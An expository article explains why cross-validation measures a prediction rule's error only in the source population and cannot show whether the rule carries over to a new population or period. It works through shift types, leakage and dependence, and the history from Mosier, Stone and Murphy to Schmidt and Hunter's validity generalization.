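# Why cross-validation does not show whether a prediction rule will work in a new population or a later period

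## What K-fold cross-validation measures and why it misses a change of population

Cross-validation estimates how large a prediction rule's errors will be on new cases. A prediction rule is a fixed formula or model that turns the measured features of a case (X) into a prediction of an outcome (Y). For example, a hospital may use one to turn a patient's age, blood pressure and scan into a risk of death within a year. Fitting a rule means choosing its numbers so that its predictions come close to the known outcomes in a set of past cases, called the derivation sample. In K-fold cross-validation, the most common version, the analyst splits the derivation sample at random into K parts. For each part, the analyst fits a rule to the other parts and tests it on the part left out. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for Australia's Defence Science and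 Technology Group, describes cross-validation as the de facto standard for checking models in machine learning.

People usually build a prediction rule to use on new cases. A model fitted in one hospital may be used in another, or a formula fitted to records from 2015 may still be in use in 2020. The source population, P, is the joint distribution of features and outcomes that produced the derivation sample. The target population, Q, is the joint distribution in the place or period where people will use the rule. Any difference between P and Q is called distribution shift, and a rule transports from P to Q if it performs as well in Q as in P. Cross-validation measures performance in P, so it provides no evidence about Q without some further reason to believe that Q is like P. This limitation is easy to prove from how the procedure works. In 1951 the psychologist Charles Mosier distinguished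 cross-validation from what he called validity-generalization, the test of a fitted rule in a different population.

### Loss, overfitting and the K folds

Errors need a scale. A loss function L assigns a number to each pair of prediction and outcome, zero when they agree and larger as they move apart. For a numerical outcome the usual choice is the squared difference. For a yes-or-no outcome it is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of a rule f in the source population is

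R(f; P) = E[L(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

which is the average loss over an endless supply of new cases from P. Nobody has an endless supply, so analysts have to estimate it.

The simplest estimate of a rule's prediction error is its average loss on the derivation sample, but this is usually too low because of overfitting, in which the rule fits chance features of the sample as well as the underlying pattern. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020) gives the standard derivation of the expected gap between this average and the error on fresh outcomes for the same cases. For squared error, the gap equals 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each outcome and the rule's prediction for that case, so it grows as outcomes have more influence on their own predictions. For ordinary least squares with p coefficients and noise variance σ², the gap is 2pσ²/n.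 With 20 coefficients, 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, the expected error is 0.8 in the sample and 1.2 on fresh outcomes.

Cross-validation removes this flattery, because no case is ever scored by a rule that was fitted to it. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, lay out the procedure for n cases and K folds:

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into K folds of n/K cases each.
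2. Set one fold aside and fit the rule to the other K − 1.
3. Apply the fitted rule to the cases in the fold set aside and record the loss on each.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, which leaves one recorded loss per case.
5. Average the n losses.

K is commonly 5 or 10, but it can be as large as n, so that each fold contains a single case. Cross-validation tests K rules, but the analyst normally uses a different one, fitted afterwards to all n cases.

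### What the average estimates

An analyst with a finished rule wants to know that rule's expected loss in P, but the cross-validation average is a poor guide to it. Bates and colleagues prove this for linear regression fitted by least squares, with normal noise of constant variance. In that setting, given the features, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals. The rule's true error depends only on the coefficients and the cross-validation score only on the residuals, so the error and the score are independent too. If outcomes are generated twice for the same patients' features, the score from the second set of outcomes is exactly as good a guide to the rule fitted to the first set as the score from the first set is.

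The score tracks the average expected loss under P of the rules that the same fitting method would produce from other samples of the same kind. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, specify that each of these samples has n − n/K cases, the number left for fitting in each turn of the procedure. With 100 cases and ten folds, the score describes rules fitted to 90. Rules fitted to fewer cases usually do a little worse, so the score tends to slightly overstate the loss of a rule fitted to all 100. How much any of this matters depends on the number of features relative to the number of cases. If the number of features stays fixed while the sample grows, the error of the rule in hand soon comes so close to the average error that the distinction hardly matters.

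The usual error bar around a cross-validation score can be too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 features, and intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula treats the recorded losses as independent, but they are correlated because the folds share most of their training cases. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which estimates the variance by running a second round of cross-validation inside the first.

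Statisticians have done a good deal of work on these defects, but each defect concerns how well the score estimates a quantity defined for P. Bates and colleagues assume, in the definitions they use, that the new test case comes from P.

### Two worlds with the same P

In two hypothetical worlds, the derivation sample comes from the same source population P, but the target population is Q₁ in one and Q₂ in the other. The prediction rule performs well in Q₁ and badly in Q₂. The cross-validation score depends only on the n cases in the sample and the random shuffle that sorts them into folds. Both are generated in the same way in the two worlds, so the score has the same probability distribution in each. Nothing computed from the score or the sample can therefore be evidence for one world over the other.

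Suppose the rule's expected loss is 1 in Q₁ and 1.64 in Q₂, as in the example below. An estimate that uses only the sample has the same distribution in both cases, so its average distance from 1 and its average distance from 1.64 must add up to at least 0.64. Its average error must therefore be at least 0.32 in at least one of the two cases.

Using more folds does not help, because raising K changes the function but not its inputs. Collecting more cases from P does not help either, because even an unlimited sample would completely reveal only P, which is the same in both worlds. A larger sample narrows the error bar around the expected loss in P, which may make matters worse in practice because a narrow interval looks reassuring. The same argument applies to other forms of internal validation, such as a single split into training and test halves, or the bootstrap, which draws new samples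 from the old one with replacement.

Experience of one population can bear on another, but the sample cannot supply the connection by itself. Outcomes observed in Q can supply it, as can a record of how similar rules performed after similar changes of population, or an assumption about what P and Q share. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) tries to put an upper bound on a classifier's error after a shift, and it starts from the premise that such a bound is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions".

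Pooling data from many hospitals or years does not make cross-validation with random folds a test of the rule in a new hospital or period. The shuffle scatters each hospital's patients across the folds, so nearly every held-out patient gets a prediction from a rule fitted to other patients of the same hospital, treated in the same years. With ten folds, the chance that all 20 patients of a small hospital land in the same fold is about 1 in 10¹⁹.

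Keevers makes the same point with students and schools. Holding out single students estimates how well a rule predicts the marks of other students at schools already in the data, while holding out whole schools estimates how well it predicts marks at new schools. His second example is a rule for predicting income that is fitted to a sample of men. The rule may do much worse for women, but the cross-validation score would not show this because the sample contains no women.

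### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, and the main kinds of shift come from asking which factor changes:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Cosma Shalizi's lecture notes on data mining at Carnegie Mellon University write the expected loss of a fixed rule as an average over x of the average loss at each x. The loss therefore depends on how common each x is and on how Y is distributed at that x. A change in either can change the loss, and the notes add that cross-validation within one data set will not detect such a change.

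In covariate shift, the mix of features changes, P(x) ≠ Q(x), while the outcome's dependence on them stays the same, P(y | x) = Q(y | x). This is harmless if the rule describes that dependence accurately everywhere, but most rules are approximations that fit best where the derivation sample was dense. Suppose Y is exactly X², and X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in P. The best straight line is then X − 1/6, with a mean squared error of about 0.006. If X is instead spread evenly between 1 and 2 in Q, the same line has a mean squared error of 1.34, over two hundred times as large, even though Y is still exactly X².

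In concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays, where patchy opacities that radiologists would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might later be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia, even though the image is the same. Shalizi's notes give Google Flu Trends as another example. That system estimated the amount of influenza in the United States from people's searches, and it stopped working when the relation between searching and being ill changed.

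Prevalence shift is defined using the second factoring. The outcome becomes more or less common, P(y) ≠ Q(y), while the features of cases and of non-cases keep their distributions, P(x | y) = Q(x | y). For example, suppose a medical test comes out positive for 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and a rule predicts illness whenever the test is positive. If half the patients are sick in P but only 10% are sick in Q, the rule's error rate falls from 25% to 13%. But the chance that a patient with a positive test is ill also falls, from 86% to 40%, so a doctor who keeps quoting the old figure will badly mislead patients even though the error rate has improved. A change in prevalence therefore alters P(y | x) too, but it differs from concept shift because P(x | y) stays the same.

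Researchers use the terms for distribution shift inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected half a dozen names for distribution shift in general. They also found one published definition of covariate shift under which P(y | x) changes, whereas most writers use the term for cases where it stays the same. They proposed defining the terms by causal direction. Covariate shift would apply to problems where the features cause the outcome, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prevalence shift to problems where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. They offered no method for cases where both factors change at once, which they considered rarer than the others and currently impossible to solve.

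*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that covariate shift alone and prevalence shift alone are too narrow for common tasks, and develops a type of shift that includes both. Concept shift compares the outcomes of cases with the same x in the two populations, so there are no cases to compare when P and Q have no feature values in common, as in the example with X². *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead matches each part of P to a nearby part of Q and compares outcomes across the matched pairs.

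The features of cases in Q are often available long before their outcomes, but they cannot by themselves show the rule's error rate in Q. In the medical test example, 35% of patients in P test positive. If an analyst knows P perfectly and learns that only 15% test positive in Q, both prevalence shift and covariate shift could explain the drop. Under prevalence shift, illness has fallen to 10% and the rule's error rate is 13%. Under covariate shift, a patient with a positive test is still 86% likely to be ill and one with a negative test still 31% likely, so the error rate is 28%.

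*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that complete knowledge of P and of the features in Q determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in Q only if assumptions about the shift leave one possible dependence of Y on X there. Tasche (2023) reaches the same conclusion about estimating how common each outcome is in Q. An analyst who assumes covariate shift can use importance weights, which count each case from P more heavily the more common its features are in Q. In the medical example, these weights would give 28%, which is correct only if the assumption holds.

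### One rule in three populations

The smallest useful example has one feature, X. In P, X has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and also has mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible rule is "predict X", and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise. An analyst who fits a straight line to 100 cases and runs ten-fold cross-validation will get a score that averages 1.02. The extra 0.02 arises because each line is estimated from only 90 cases. With 10,000 cases the score will be 1.00, give or take 0.014.

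Now let the slope in Q be 0.2, so that Y = 0.2X + noise. This is concept shift. The rule's error on a case is the noise minus 0.8X, and its mean squared error is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. Predicting the mean for everybody would give a lower error, 1.04. But the correlation between X and Y is still positive, at 0.20, so cases with higher predictions tend to have higher outcomes, and an evaluator who looked only at the correlation might well approve the rule. Multiplying every prediction by 0.2 would bring the error back to 1, but nobody can know that this is the right factor without outcomes from Q.

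Suppose instead that the slope stays at 1 and only the variance of X falls, to 0.25. This is covariate shift. The rule is still correct at every value of X, so its error stays at 1. But the correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.45, because X varies less in Q and so accounts for a smaller share of the variation in the outcome.

| Population | Error of "predict X" | Error of predicting the mean | Correlation of X and Y | Cross-validation score in P |
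|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.71 | about 1 |
| Q with slope 0.2 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.20 | about 1 |
| Q with variance of X at 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.45 | about 1 |

The rule gets worse in both targets when judged by correlation, but when judged by squared error it fails in only one and does as well as before in the other. Whether a rule transports therefore depends partly on the measure of performance, yet the last column is the same whichever measure the analyst chooses.

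Once outcomes from Q are available, the score from P can serve as a baseline. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) recommends comparing the loss in Q with the loss on held-out cases from P rather than on the training cases. Using the training loss would wrongly attribute the effect of overfitting to the change from P to Q.

### Leakage and dependence between cases

Cross-validation can also be wrong about P itself, but those failures have different remedies from the one described above.

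One of them is data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between features and outcome that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. In a typical example, an analyst uses all the cases to search thousands of features for the ones that best predict the outcome, and only then splits the data into folds. The held-out cases have already helped to choose the features, so the score can look good even when every feature is noise. In another example, a study predicted high blood pressure from features that included whether a person used blood-pressure drugs.

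Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In the typical case, analysts can prevent leakage by keeping the held-out cases out of every step of the fitting, including the choice of features. This stops leakage from inflating the score for P, but it gives no new information about how the rule will perform in Q.

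The boundary between leakage and a change of population is not sharp. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's three main headings covers test sets that do not come from the distribution the scientific claim is about, and their examples include testing in one region while making claims about others, which is very close to a change of population. Yet they also describe a rule's failure in a similar but distinct population as "related but distinct" from leakage. On their account, the difference depends on what the researcher claims, so the same score may be sound evidence about one hospital but leaky evidence about all hospitals. For prediction, it seems better to reserve "leakage" for faults that would make the score misleading even for new cases from P.

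A student project in Shalizi's notes shows why. A classifier sorted microscope images of biopsies into healthy and diseased, cross-validated extremely well, and failed on new data. The pathologists had photographed the two kinds of tissue in separate batches, with the light coming from the left for the healthy samples and from the right for the diseased ones, and the classifier had learned to tell them apart by the direction of the light. It would have kept working on new slides photographed the same way, so the cross-validation score was accurate for P. But P included the lighting difference, which other laboratories had no reason to share.

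The other failure comes from dependence between cases. Patients of one hospital share its staff, equipment and habits, so their outcomes are correlated even after the rule has taken their features into account. Malik works out a regression in which any two outcomes, whether in the training or the test part, have the same correlation ρ. A total variance of 1 and ρ = 0.5 would describe cases that all come from one hospital, with half the variance due to that hospital's effect. With few features and many cases, the error on the test part is then about 0.5, because the rule's constant term includes the hospital's effect. For a patient of another hospital of the same kind, the error is about 1.5, because the prediction still includes the old hospital's effect and lacks the new one's.

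Cross-validation can be valid for correlated data, although Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, find repeated claims in the literature that it cannot. They prove that the score is unbiased whenever the held-out cases are related to their training cases in the same way as future cases will be related to the training data. Random folds meet this condition when the future cases are new patients at the same hospitals, but they make the rule look better than it is when the future cases come from new hospitals. Yuval and Rosset extend the result from squared error to any loss, and estimate the bias so that the analyst can add it back to the score. Their correction requires a model of the dependence and assumes that the effects of new hospitals come from the same distribution as the effects of the old ones.

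When the next hospital is drawn from the same pool as those in the sample, the only problem is dependence among patients from the same hospital, and an analyst can get a valid estimate of the rule's performance by holding out whole hospitals instead of single patients. But a hospital that uses a different scanner or sees a different mix of diseases from any in the pool is a change of population, and the sample contains no hospital of that kind to hold out.

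## Mosier's 1951 distinction between cross-validation and validity-generalization

The practice of testing a prediction rule on held-back cases developed partly in psychology. Employers and schools chose among applicants using regression equations that combined each person's scores on several tests. Psychologists had been splitting samples for about twenty years when Mosier distinguished cross-validation from validity-generalization in 1951. In the 1970s statisticians turned cross-validation into a general method, but not validity-generalization.

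### Shrinkage

Psychologists judged a regression equation by its multiple correlation, R, the correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes in the sample used to derive it. In 1931 Selmer Larson studied what happens to R on new cases. According to Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, Larson randomly divided the sample of an educational study, built the equation on one part and tested it on the other. The correlation was lower in the second part, a drop that psychologists call shrinkage.

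In *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019) quote Larson, who cared about shrinkage because people ordinarily use a regression equation on data other than those that produced it. Larson also wrote that theorists expected some loss even on a second data set "strictly comparable" to the first, and a larger loss for equations with more variables. This shrinkage comes from overfitting alone, so it can occur without a change of population.

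Larson proposed a formula for estimating the loss without a second sample, and R. J. Wherry improved it in the same year. Herzberg (1969), in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation*, gives the version that usually carries Wherry's name, although Wherry's original differed slightly. For n cases and p features it is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

With 100 cases, 10 features and an R of 0.50, the adjusted R is 0.41.

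Herzberg points out that this figure estimates the correlation that the best possible equation would reach in the population. Nobody has that equation, so a user needs to know the correlation that the equation fitted to a sample would reach there. On average, the correlation is highest for the fitted equation in the derivation sample, lower for the best possible equation in the population, and lowest for the fitted equation in the population. Trying the fitted equation on a second sample from the same population estimates this last correlation.

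Other psychologists ran such trials. In a 1941 study of success in marriage, Paul Horst found that predictability dropped from an "original" sample to a "check" sample. Stone reports that the size of the drop depended strongly on how Horst had built the predictor. In 1950 the Psychometric Society held a symposium on cross-validation, and the papers by Mosier, Edward Cureton, Raymond Katzell and Wherry appeared the following year. Cureton's paper already gives the modern explanation, that least squares "over-fits". He thought that weighting all the standardized test scores equally would probably predict better in a second sample than the fitted weights would.

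The terminology was not yet settled. Cureton used "validation sample" for the sample used to derive the weights, whereas Herzberg used it for the second sample, used to test those weights.

### The two tests

Mosier insisted that an analyst who derives weights from one sample must measure their effectiveness on "a separate, independent sample". This requirement does not specify where the second sample should come from. It could be drawn separately from the source population P, be the other half of a random sample from P, or come from another population Q, and in each case it would be independent of the first. Mosier's terms for the designs specify the second sample's source.

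In cross-validation, the cases used to set the weights and the cases used to test them both come from P. A good result supports using the rule on further cases from P. If the result is bad, the rule has little predictive value in P, perhaps because chance influenced its weights too much. If chance is the cause, the analyst can collect more cases, drop some features or use something like Cureton's equal weights.

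Splitting one sample in half wastes data, because half the cases are used only to fit the rule and the other half only to test it. Mosier proposed using each half for both. In this procedure, now known as double cross-validation, the analyst fits one equation to each half and tests it on the other half, which produces two estimates of predictive accuracy (Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker, 1979, *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*). De Rooij and colleagues regard this as the first K-fold cross-validation, with K equal to 2. The second test adds precision, but both tests use cases from P.

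In validity-generalization, a researcher estimates the weights in population P and tests them in population Q. A good result is direct evidence that the rule works in Q, but it does not settle how well the rule will work in a third population. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the rule may have failed through overfitting, the change of population, or both.

Running both tests helps to separate the causes of a drop in correlation. Suppose an equation has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome in its derivation sample, 0.40 in a large new sample from P and 0.25 in a large sample from Q. The fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is shrinkage, and the further fall to 0.25 comes from the change of population. Someone who saw only the 0.50 and the 0.25 might blame overfitting for the whole drop and collect more cases from P, which could not recover the 0.15 lost in moving to Q.

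The analyst can also fit new weights in Q. If the new equation reaches 0.40 on fresh cases there, the old weights were wrong for Q and refitting fixes the problem. If it also reaches only 0.25, better weights for the same features will not help. The features may be less informative in Q, or they may vary less there, as in the earlier example where a rule's correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.45 although its accuracy was unchanged.

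The rule's correlation in Q also has no fixed place in Herzberg's order. Shrinkage lowers the expected correlation, but a change of population can raise or lower it. In the example just mentioned, the correlation would rise from 0.71 in the original population to 0.89 in Q if X had a variance of 4 in Q instead of 0.25. A shrinkage formula cannot account for this change because it uses only the number of cases, the number of features and the correlation in the derivation sample.

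Both of Mosier's terms have changed in meaning. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter later used "validity generalization" for a method of judging how much a test's correlation with job performance varies between workplaces, and medical researchers now usually call testing a prediction rule in a different population "external validation". "Cross-validation" is still used, but in a narrower sense. Herzberg describes early investigators as applying the weights from one sample to a second sample, which they might have collected separately. By 1983 the most common design was to draw a single sample and divide it.

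### Murphy's simulation

In 1983 the psychologist Kevin Murphy published *Fooling Yourself with Cross-Validation*, a criticism of the single-sample design. He ran a small Monte Carlo study, in which a computer generates artificial data from a population whose true relationships the researcher knows. Murphy used unrepresentative samples, which gave results he knew to be invalid in the population as a whole. When he divided each sample into a derivation part and a holdout part, the invalid results still held up well on the holdout cases.

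It is easy to build a case in which this happens. Suppose a firm gives every applicant a test and hires them all on trial. Among all applicants, test score and job performance are unrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The firm keeps only those whose score and performance add up to more than zero, and an analyst later fits a rule to the records of the people it kept. In those records the correlation between score and performance is −0.47, because anyone with a low score had to perform well to stay. The best straight line is

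predicted performance = 0.83 − 0.47 × test score.

This line will predict well when tested on a random split of the records, because the firm's selection has shaped both halves in the same way. With many records, an equation fitted to one half predicts the other with a mean squared error of about 0.53 and a correlation of about 0.47 between predictions and outcomes. For new applicants, the correlation is zero and the error is 1.90, nearly twice the error of 1.00 from predicting average performance for everyone. A firm that used the rule to hire would reject people with high scores for no reason.

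Wherry's formula would do no better. With 200 records it lowers the correlation from 0.47 to 0.46, which is a sensible allowance for overfitting with one feature but does not account for how the firm chose whom to keep. Splitting one sample and applying a shrinkage formula both correct for random sampling error, but neither corrects for a sample that misrepresents the population. Murphy therefore concluded that splitting had no clear advantage over a formula and was not worth the effort or the lost cases.

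Drasgow and colleagues had already measured how much splitting a sample lowers a cross-validation estimate. They simulated regressions with 4, 8 or 12 features and samples of 30 to 240 cases, drawing 100 samples for each combination of settings. In one population, 12 features could explain 45% of the variation in the outcome. Equations fitted to 60 cases explained 35% of it on average. Double cross-validation of 60 cases gave an estimate of 26%, because each equation it tested was fitted to only 30 cases. One shrinkage formula was almost unbiased and let the analyst fit the equation to every case. Two others that earlier writers had recommended gave estimates that were far too low in small samples.

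Murphy's case against splitting is weaker now than it was in 1983. Ten-fold cross-validation fits each rule to 90% of the cases instead of half, so it loses much less accuracy. The formulas are also limited to least-squares regression and rest on assumptions about how the data are distributed, whereas cross-validation works for almost any method of fitting. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, notes that cross-validation needs only an estimator and a loss function, which makes it arguably the most widely applicable way to compare models. Neural networks have no counterpart to Wherry's formula that an analyst could use instead.

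None of this addresses Murphy's other point. In the example of the firm, neither ten-fold cross-validation nor a fresh sample of the people it kept would show that the rule is false. A test can show whether the rule works for applicants only if it includes people the firm let go.

### Stone's general method

Mervyn Stone presented his 1974 paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973. Earlier writers had mostly used held-out cases to judge a rule after building it. Stone used them to choose the rule as well, and then to judge the whole process of choosing. He worked with the version of cross-validation that leaves out one case at a time, which Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey had described in general terms in 1968. His method has three steps:

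1. Write down a family of candidate rules that differ in some setting, such as the number of terms in an equation.
2. For each setting, leave out every case in turn, fit the rule to the others and record the loss on the case left out. Choose the setting with the lowest average loss.
3. To assess the choice, leave out one case, repeat the whole of step 2 on the remaining cases and test the chosen rule on the case left out. Do this for every case and average the losses.

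The third step is necessary because the lowest score in step 2 is usually too optimistic. Some settings score well partly by luck, and choosing the lowest score favours them.

Stone's main example used measurements from the orbits of 27 satellites, which reveal small differences between the northern and southern halves of the Earth's gravitational field. He had to decide how many terms, up to 16, to include in an equation for the field. Eight terms gave the lowest average squared error, 1.17, but the assessment in step 3 gave 1.63. The choice was fairly stable, as the procedure chose eight terms 25 times and nine terms twice when Stone left out one satellite at a time.

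The higher figure accounts for the error from choosing among 16 equations, which naive cross-validation would miss. It could still be wrong for an orbit unlike any of the 27.

In his short history of the subject, Stone distinguished controlled from uncontrolled ways of dividing data in two. A statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample controls the division. Stone's example of an uncontrolled division was Frances Simon's 1971 work on predicting crime, where several years might separate the sample used to build the rule from the sample used to test it. In Mosier's terms, the two divisions can provide different kinds of test, because offenders and policing may change in that time. But Stone classified the designs by who controls the division rather than by which population supplies the test data, so he treated both as the same basic form of assessment.

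In a footnote, he preferred to call the result "assessment" rather than "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it". He also quoted the statistician Francis Anscombe, who held that the only real validation of a statistical analysis is confirmation by independent observations.

Several statisticians who commented on the paper made this point. R. R. Hocking said that cross-validation "only simulates validation", though he thought it better than ignoring the problem. He added that equations chosen by Stone's method or competing methods often did poorly on independent observations. George Barnard noted that Stone's diagram of conventional statistics had an outlet leading to future data from the area where people would apply the results, while his diagram of cross-validation had none. Barnard considered repeated observation the basis of science, so he wanted analysts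 to use cross-validation only when they had to.

Philip Dawid asked what the cross-validation score estimates. Stone had avoided probability models, but Dawid argued that judging the method rationally required one. He assumed that past and future cases form a random sample from a single distribution. From this he derived an early form of the result described above, that the score estimates an average over rules fitted to slightly smaller samples. His assumption became the usual setting for the theory. Half a century later, Lei's review also focuses on independent cases from one distribution. Its brief history of cross-validation covers Larson, Mosteller and Tukey, Stone, and Seymour Geisser, but does not mention Mosier.

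Geisser, who had independently developed much the same method, suggested in his comments that analysts should choose which cases to leave out based on the kind of prediction they want to make. For data in several groups, he proposed leaving out one observation from each group at once to predict the next observation in every group, or leaving out observations from only one group if that was the group of interest. This anticipates Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition that held-out cases should be related to the training data in the same way as future cases will be. In both of Geisser's examples, however, the analyst already has data from any group for which the rule must make predictions.

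## The view that predictive validity usually carries over

In the example above, an equation's correlation with the outcome fell from 0.40 in P to 0.25 in Q, and both samples were large. Few employers have large samples. If the true correlation in a workplace is 0.40, the correlation in a sample of 30 workers will be 0.25 or less about one time in five by chance.

The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most apparent failures of hiring tests to carry over to new workplaces are of this kind. Personnel psychologists call the correlation between a test and later job performance the test's validity. Schmidt and Hunter thought a test that is valid for a job in one workplace will nearly always be valid for similar jobs elsewhere. Their method, called validity generalization, pools correlations from many workplaces, unlike Mosier's method of the same name.

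### Situational specificity

From about 1925 into the 1970s, the prevailing belief was that a test's validity depends on the workplace, a view called situational specificity. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe the reasoning in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology*. Two firms might both employ clerks, but the work could differ in ways too subtle for a job analysis to detect, so every employer would need its own validity study.

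Validities varied a great deal from study to study. DeGeest and Schmidt blame small samples and a misuse of significance tests. In many areas of research, a study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a real relationship. About half the studies therefore reported a relationship and half reported none, and reviewers looked for differences between the workplaces to explain the conflict.

In 1977 Schmidt and Hunter proposed that a test's validity might differ between studies without any real difference between workplaces. According to Cascio and Aguinis (2005), in *Test Development and Use*, they listed seven reasons this could happen, the most important being sampling error. The weaker form of their claim is that a test keeps some useful validity almost everywhere, and the stronger form is that its validity for a given kind of job is the same everywhere. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993)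 acknowledged in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* that the weaker claim was widely accepted by then and the stronger one much less so.

### Subtracting the noise

The method starts from a set of studies that correlate one kind of test with performance in one kind of job.

1. Calculate the mean correlation, r, and the variance of the correlations across studies.
2. Calculate the variance that sampling error alone would produce, (1 − r²)² / (N − 1), where N is the number of workers in a study.
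3. Subtract this from the observed variance, along with any variance expected because some studies measured performance less reliably or covered a narrower range of test scores.
4. Correct the mean and the remaining standard deviation for the average effect of unreliable measures and restricted range.

Suppose the mean correlation is 0.25 and each study has 68 workers. The expected sampling variance is (1 − 0.0625)² / 67 = 0.0131, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.11. Even if the true correlation were 0.25 in every workplace, about one study in twenty would produce a correlation below 0.03 or above 0.47, and only slightly more than half would reach statistical significance. If the observed standard deviation across studies is 0.13, the observed variance is 0.0169. Sampling error then explains 78% of that variance, and the remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation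 of about 0.06.

The corrections in step 4 can be large. Supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance, and this lowers the correlation. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, meaning that 60% of their variance reflects real differences between workers, dividing by the square root of 0.60 raises the mean from 0.25 to 0.32. Range restriction lowers the correlation too, because the people a firm employs usually differ less in their test scores than its applicants do. If k is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the workers', the usual correction is

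corrected r = k·r / √(1 + (k² − 1)·r²).

With k = 1.5, this correction raises the mean validity from 0.25 to 0.36, and the two corrections together raise it to 0.47. They also increase the remaining standard deviation from 0.06 to about 0.11. If true validities are normally distributed, 80% of workplaces would then have a validity between 0.33 and 0.60.

### The case that little real variation remains

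The strongest evidence comes from repeated studies in a single setting. If differences between workplaces cause validities to vary, then studies of the same job in the same organization, with the same test and measure of performance, should agree. Schmidt and colleagues report two such investigations, from 1984 and 1985. In both, the validities varied about as much as they typically do between different settings, and sampling error accounted for all the variation. This removes the main reason earlier psychologists had for believing in situational specificity, since sampling error alone can produce the spread they observed. Small real differences between settings could still exist, because they would be hard to detect amid that much sampling error.

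Schmidt and colleagues also cite three projects in which one research team used the same tests and performance measures in many organizations and checked the data carefully. On average, sampling error and other artifacts explained all the variation between settings. DeGeest and Schmidt give an example with 16 studies of a clerical test. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 and only half were statistically significant, but sampling error explained 98% of the variance. After correction, the mean correlation was 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

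Results from less carefully controlled studies are less clear-cut. Schmidt and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of American studies of clerical workers from the 1920s to the 1970s, divided into 32 sets by type of test and job. The older version of their method explained, on average, 70% of the variance in the correlations. Using the mean correlation in the sampling-error formula and removing some unusually noisy kinds of correlation raised this to 82%. With a better correction for range restriction as well, the average remaining standard deviation fell from 0.150 to 0.106. For five well-established abilities, such as verbal ability and reasoning, 87% of the variance was explained and the remaining standard deviation was 0.097.

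They attributed the remainder to six artifacts they could not correct for, including data errors and differences in workers' experience. They concluded that there was "essentially no situational variance" for these abilities in similar jobs, but acknowledged that the results were also consistent with a very small amount of real variation.

### The 75% rule

Schmidt and Hunter turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb. If the artifacts an analyst can correct explain at least 75% of the variance, the analyst may assume that uncorrected artifacts explain the rest and treat validity as constant. The worked case meets this threshold because the corrected artifacts explain 78% of the variance.

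The percentage depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much validity really varies, so small studies make validity look constant. If the real variation in the worked case stayed the same but each study had 30 workers, sampling error would explain 89% of the variance. With 400 workers it would explain only 37%, and the same test would not meet the rule.

The rule also has low power to detect real variation when there are few studies. Suppose true validities have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the middle 80% of workplaces have validities between 0.12 and 0.38. With ten studies of 68 workers each, the rule would still miss this variation about one time in three.

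The percentage of variance explained by artifacts can be unstable. In the original analysis of the clerical data, it ranged from 23% to 377% across the 32 sets. A figure above 100% means that the correlations happened to vary less than expected from sampling error, and the 377% came from only seven studies with a total of 289 workers. Chance is a much poorer explanation for the 23%, which came from 45 studies of typing, dictation and similar performance tests. Even after the refinements, artifacts explained only 33% of the variance in that set, and the remaining standard deviation was 0.32.

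Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017) tested the assumption that uncorrected artifacts explain the remaining variance. They examined 741 sets of pooled results from 24 published meta-analyses and compared broad sets with more specific ones. If artifacts such as calculation errors were responsible, sorting the studies into more specific groups should not have reduced the remaining variance much. It fell by 73.1% on average, which suggests that much of it reflected real differences between the situations combined in the broader sets. Estimates usually became precise enough to generalize only when the groups were so specific that few situations remained to generalize to.

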